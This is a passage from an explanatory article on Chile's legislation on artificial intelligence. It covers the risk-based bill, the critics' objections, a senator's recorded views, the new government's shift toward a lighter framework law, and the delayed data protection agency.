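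The electricity comparison is not entirely fair because the bill classifies uses of AI, so surgery and customer service could fall into different categories. According to CADE, Science Minister Aldo Valle, Etcheverry's successor, made the same point for the government, saying the issue was "under which rules" AI would be used rather than whether Chile would use it. But the approved text weakens this defence by defining "use" to include developing and testing a system. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to classify it before knowing what customers would do with it.

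The study proposes dropping the risk categories and their fines and relying on civil courts instead. A company that had certified its compliance with recognised technical standards would be legally presumed to have taken due care. This would spare companies much of the paperwork, but it depends on injured people suing. The study notes that digital harms are often small, spread across many people and difficult to value, and that often nobody has standing to sue over them. The rejected job applicant would be worse off, because she would have to discover the bias and then overcome the presumption in court. For AI used by the state, the study recommends audits before deployment, which is stricter than the bill it criticises.

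Civil liability was already contentious. The presidential message describes the right to sue as fault-based, but article 28 of the original bill doesn't mention fault, so what a victim must prove is debatable. *Explorando la responsabilidad civil y el riesgo en el proyecto de ley* (Diez, 2024) analyses that article. The judiciary (Poder Judicial) also commented on it in the Supreme Court's report on the bill, because the article affects the civil courts' powers.

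Amunátegui and colleagues summarise the objections other critics raised with deputies in 2024. Amazon considered the definitions of unacceptable and high risk too broad. ALAI, an association of internet companies, warned of administrative burdens and legal uncertainty. The Transparency Council found the provisions on transparency and explainability inadequate, and feared that premature regulation would restrict systems people already used. The Chamber later gave the Transparency Council a larger role and removed the advisory council, so the approved text may address some of these complaints.

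Enforcement is the most serious problem. Experts consulted in 2024 doubted that the agency would have enough trained staff and expected some companies to hide their use of AI because they couldn't afford to comply. A system in which companies classify themselves is especially vulnerable to such concealment. Under the original bill, the Science Ministry's budget would cover the first year, with a possible supplement from the Treasury, but the bill doesn't estimate the cost of the agency's new work.

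The ministry's main reply to its critics was that systems would need no prior authorisation under the bill and that compliance would be checked afterwards. This answers anyone who confuses the bill with the deputies' permit system, but it only partly answers the complaint about cost. A high-risk system must have documentation, logs and human oversight built in from the start, so a company would pay for most of this before its first sale. To reduce that burden, the government offered test environments and lighter rules for small firms. It also argued in the presidential message that broad, simple standards, with the details left to regulations, would adapt better to a changing technology, but this approach is also why the supermarket chain could not tell from the bill whether its hiring tool was high-risk.

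## What Pugh said about regulating AI, and where the bills stand

Two texts with known dates record Pugh's views on regulating AI. They are the motion of June 2023 and a short statement he gave that December to an organisation of legislatures. Both predate the government bill of May 2024. There is no known comment by him on that bill, and his political allies and other bills don't reliably show what he thought of it.

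In the motion (Senado de Chile), Pugh and four other senators argued that it was not possible for the time being to regulate AI as a whole and that the law would probably have to go area by area. The government's framework bill, which came eleven months later, did the opposite. The motion is not an objection to that bill, because the senators wrote before it existed and limited their claim to the present. All five signed the motion, and there is no way to tell which of them wrote the argument.

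### The meeting with a negotiator of the EU AI Act

By December 2023 Pugh was co-chair of the Digital Caucus of ParlAmericas, an organisation of 35 national legislatures in the Americas and the Caribbean. The caucus had started that June. On 14 December it held the first of a series of online discussions on AI, according to ParlAmericas' *Parlamentarios y parlamentarias intercambian experiencias legislativas actuales sobre gobernanza* (2023). Pugh sat on the panel with Francesco Sorbara, a Canadian member of parliament, and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament. Benifei was one of the two members steering the EU AI Act through the Parliament, and European negotiators had agreed on its main terms less than a week earlier.

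The panel discussed how regulation could reduce gender bias and other prejudices in AI without stifling innovation. In his published statement, Pugh talked mainly about the forum and said little about rules for AI. He welcomed the caucus as a community "where we can exchange good legislative practices" and look for answers to shared problems. He did not use the statement to endorse the European model, or mention risk categories or any Chilean bill in it.

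ParlAmericas' *Experiencias legislativas actuales sobre gobernanza de la inteligencia artificial* (2023) summarises the meeting, in which more than 60 people from 22 countries took part. The meeting concluded that countries should have laws that protect people from privacy breaches and cyberattacks. It also concluded that countries should harmonise their rules, because companies develop and sell AI across borders, while drafting proposals that suit their own circumstances. The first conclusion fits Pugh's work on cybersecurity, but the summary attributes none of the conclusions to him, and he may not have agreed with all of them even though he was a co-chair.

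ParlAmericas published a video of the session, which is the best place to check what Pugh told the panel about Chile. His appearance beside Benifei may also have led people to believe that he had written a bill on the European model, but neither document supports this.

The lack of a known statement by Pugh on the government bill is only weak evidence that he had nothing to say about it. His views could be in Senate committee reports or session records that the press did not cover. He or his staff could also have commented in private. The Science Ministry's slides, *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), mention three working groups that the ministry led for legislators' advisers, the Senate's experts and industry.

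### Pugh's last five months in the Senate

The Chamber passed the merged bill on 13 October 2025, and it went to the Senate's science and technology committee, on which Pugh sat. He left the Senate almost five months later, on 11 March 2026. There is no known speech, amendment or proposal by him on the bill from this period.

Pugh had few formal opportunities to influence the merged bill. The committee did not vote on it in general until November 2026, and it set the deadline for amendments a month after that. He left before the Senate took any vote on the bill and before the normal period for amending it. If he attended committee meetings, he could have questioned witnesses or argued his case there. National elections in November and December 2025 and the February recess also left senators little time for the bill.

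The bill continued to move slowly after he left. The committee discussed it on 15 June 2026, eight months after it reached the Senate, and agreed to continue at a later session, according to *Movimientos de proyectos relevantes*, a list of bills that Chile's National Chamber of Commerce (CNC) follows. The document lists no vote and no next meeting.

### The new government turns away from Europe

President José Antonio Kast took office the day Pugh left the Senate. His science minister, Ximena Lincolao, decided to rewrite the Boric bill, and by late August the government was promising an amendment to replace all of it. According to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026), she called the existing text "incongruous" and objected that it relied on a European law built around preventing risks and prohibiting uses. The government preferred the approach of the United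 States and Singapore, which it saw as encouraging investment and innovation.

*Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (Corvalán, 2026) reported in early September that experts warned the hard part would be cutting bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected. Later that month, Lincolao went to Washington, where her delegation visited NASA and the White House and wanted to learn how other countries handle standards and governance (Corvalán, 2026, *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca*). The replacement text was still not ready.

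When she returned, Lincolao told Gómez (2026), in *Ximena Lincolao*, that the choice between innovation and safety was a false dilemma and that she wanted a flexible framework law. She accepted that AI would increase unemployment but was counting on training to help, and she thought fear was the wrong tone for the debate because it paralyses people. The new text would have no risk categories and would allow development, testing and experimentation "at all levels", according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026).

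The dilemma is partly real. The Santiago supermarket chain would have to pay for data checks and human oversight of its hiring software, but without them it might never discover that the software gives mothers lower scores. Some rules help both sides, since a company is more likely to buy a tool it can trust, but others involve a choice about who bears the burden. Lincolao's case against copying Europe is stronger, because the EU's duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

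By early November, Segpres, the Finance Ministry and the President's advisers had also raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to her draft, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). The fiscal dispute concerned a proposal to give technology firms 100% accelerated depreciation. Normally, a company that buys servers deducts their cost from its taxable profits over several years. Under the proposal, it could deduct the whole cost at once, so the state would collect tax revenue later.

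### A committee vote on a text the government meant to replace

The five senators on the committee had been waiting for the government's text. When it did not arrive, they voted on the bill they had and approved it in general with no votes against, which sent it to the full Senate. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) lists the senators as Rojo Edwards, who chairs the committee, Daniella Cicardini, Ricardo Celis, Luciano Cruz-Coke and Manuel José Ossandón. The committee provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments and expected the Science Ministry to file its proposal by then.

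The bill they approved still had the European-style structure that the minister wanted to replace, but it is hard to infer which model senators prefer from a vote on the bill in general. There is no known report of a vote by the full Senate, or any sign that the government has declared the bill urgent.

### What the December text would change

The government met the deadline. According to Olmos and Rivera, its text is a framework law that focuses strongly on the state, allows people to develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation, and leaves penalties to sectoral and general laws. Lincolao said the text "enshrines the freedom to innovate".

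The promise of no prior authorisation changes little, because the Boric bill had already dropped the deputies' permits. The bigger change is that the new text would drop the Boric bill's own scale of fines and leave punishment to whichever other law applied. If the filed version also drops the risk categories, as Lincolao said in October it would, little of the European structure will remain.

Under this arrangement, the woman whom the supermarket's software rejected would have to rely on the ordinary rules against discrimination at work and, once they apply, the new rules on personal data. Those laws may well cover her case, but the company would not face a separate fine for failing to test the software. The arrangement works best where a strong regulator already exists, as in banking, and worst where people have to notice the harm themselves.

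If the framework had no penalties, more offences would also be left to the Penal Code. The man who cloned a daughter's voice would still be liable for fraud, and the motion Pugh signed could still raise his minimum sentence. On this point, the government has moved closer to the senators' 2023 argument that each area needs its own rules. There is no evidence that Pugh had any part in the change or supports it.

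Two disputes remain open, over the use of copyrighted works and over tax incentives. Olmos and Rivera reported that both would be left for the debate in Congress. In July, Finance Minister Jorge Quiroz had already promised a third version of an article on AI and intellectual property in the government's large economic reform bill, and members of the Senate's finance committee seriously doubted that the article belonged in that bill, according to El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026). Legislators cannot add the tax incentives without the President.

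The Senate now has to choose between two quite different laws or combine them. Gutiérrez and Hurtado (2026), in *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe*, contrast Chile with Peru, which passed a law and its detailed regulation before turning to its national strategy and ethical guidelines. Chile took the reverse order. That gave it more time to see what Europe did, but it also meant that the government that designed the bill left office before it became law.

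### An enforcer that does not exist yet

The data protection agency that would enforce the Boric bill depends on the 2024 data protection law, which was not due to take effect until 1 December 2026. The law's new rules on profiling and automated decisions were to start the same day.

On 1 September the government asked Congress for another year. It argued that the agency had to be in place and issue guidance before companies could be expected to comply, according to Carey's *Government submits bill postponing by one year the entry into force* (2026), a law firm's summary. The bill made other changes:

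- The agency's board would grow from three members to five, and three of them would have to be present for it to act.
- In the first twelve months, the agency could give any organisation a written reprimand, an option the 2024 law reserved for smaller firms.
- The board could issue instructions before the law took effect, but nobody would have to follow them until then.

By the end of October, senators had shortened the delay, with the new date set for October 2027 (CNN Chile, *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027*, 2026). The Chamber gave the change final congressional approval in November (El Mostrador, *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales*, 2026). The exact date is 15 October 2027 (24 Horas, *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen*, 2026). The President still had to sign and publish the change before 1 December to stop the law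 from taking effect on the original date. These reports predate that deadline, so they do not show whether he did.

The agency had not yet been set up. El Mostrador's *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), a column of 21 November, argued that the extra ten and a half months made sense only if the government used them to appoint the board, set up the agency and publish guidance on time. Appointments could take a while because the President proposes the board members but two thirds of the Senate must agree, as Senado de Chile explains, so he is likely to need opposition votes. The September bill addressed this possible delay by treating his candidates as accepted if the Senate missed its deadline. It also required the first appointments at least twelve months before the law took effect. With a start date of 15 October 2027, they would have been due by 15 October 2026, before the Chamber voted, so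 Congress must have changed or dropped that rule.

Despite the postponement, an AI law may still have an enforcer when it takes effect. If Congress passed the Boric bill during 2027 and kept its original timetable, the duties would start in January 2028, when the agency should have been running for about eleven weeks. Its staff would be handling their first complaints about personal data while learning to audit AI systems.

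CNN Chile, drawing on the Senate's explanation, describes the enforcer in the Chamber's version differently, as a new institution that would supervise compliance, impose fines and audit high-risk systems. Creating one would require a proposal from Kast's government, which is moving away from doing so.

The delay could matter more under the December text. Because that text leaves penalties to other laws, many of the penalties for misusing personal data in AI systems would probably come from the new data protection law. If Congress passed the text quickly, companies could operate for months under its promise of freedom to innovate before the new data rules applied. Until then, the 1999 data protection law would remain in force, but no specialised agency enforces it.

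### Narrower AI bills

Congress is also considering several smaller bills, most of them about the misuse of AI to imitate or harm people. The deputies' bill on deepfakes, or digital replicas of people, appears to be the furthest along. Cooperativa reported that it had passed its first general vote in July 2026. Other bills would amend the Penal Code to cover AI-generated intimate images, impersonation and the misuse of AI in general. If the deepfake bill and the government's December text both pass, Chile could regulate faked videos more strictly than software that decides which job applicants get interviews.
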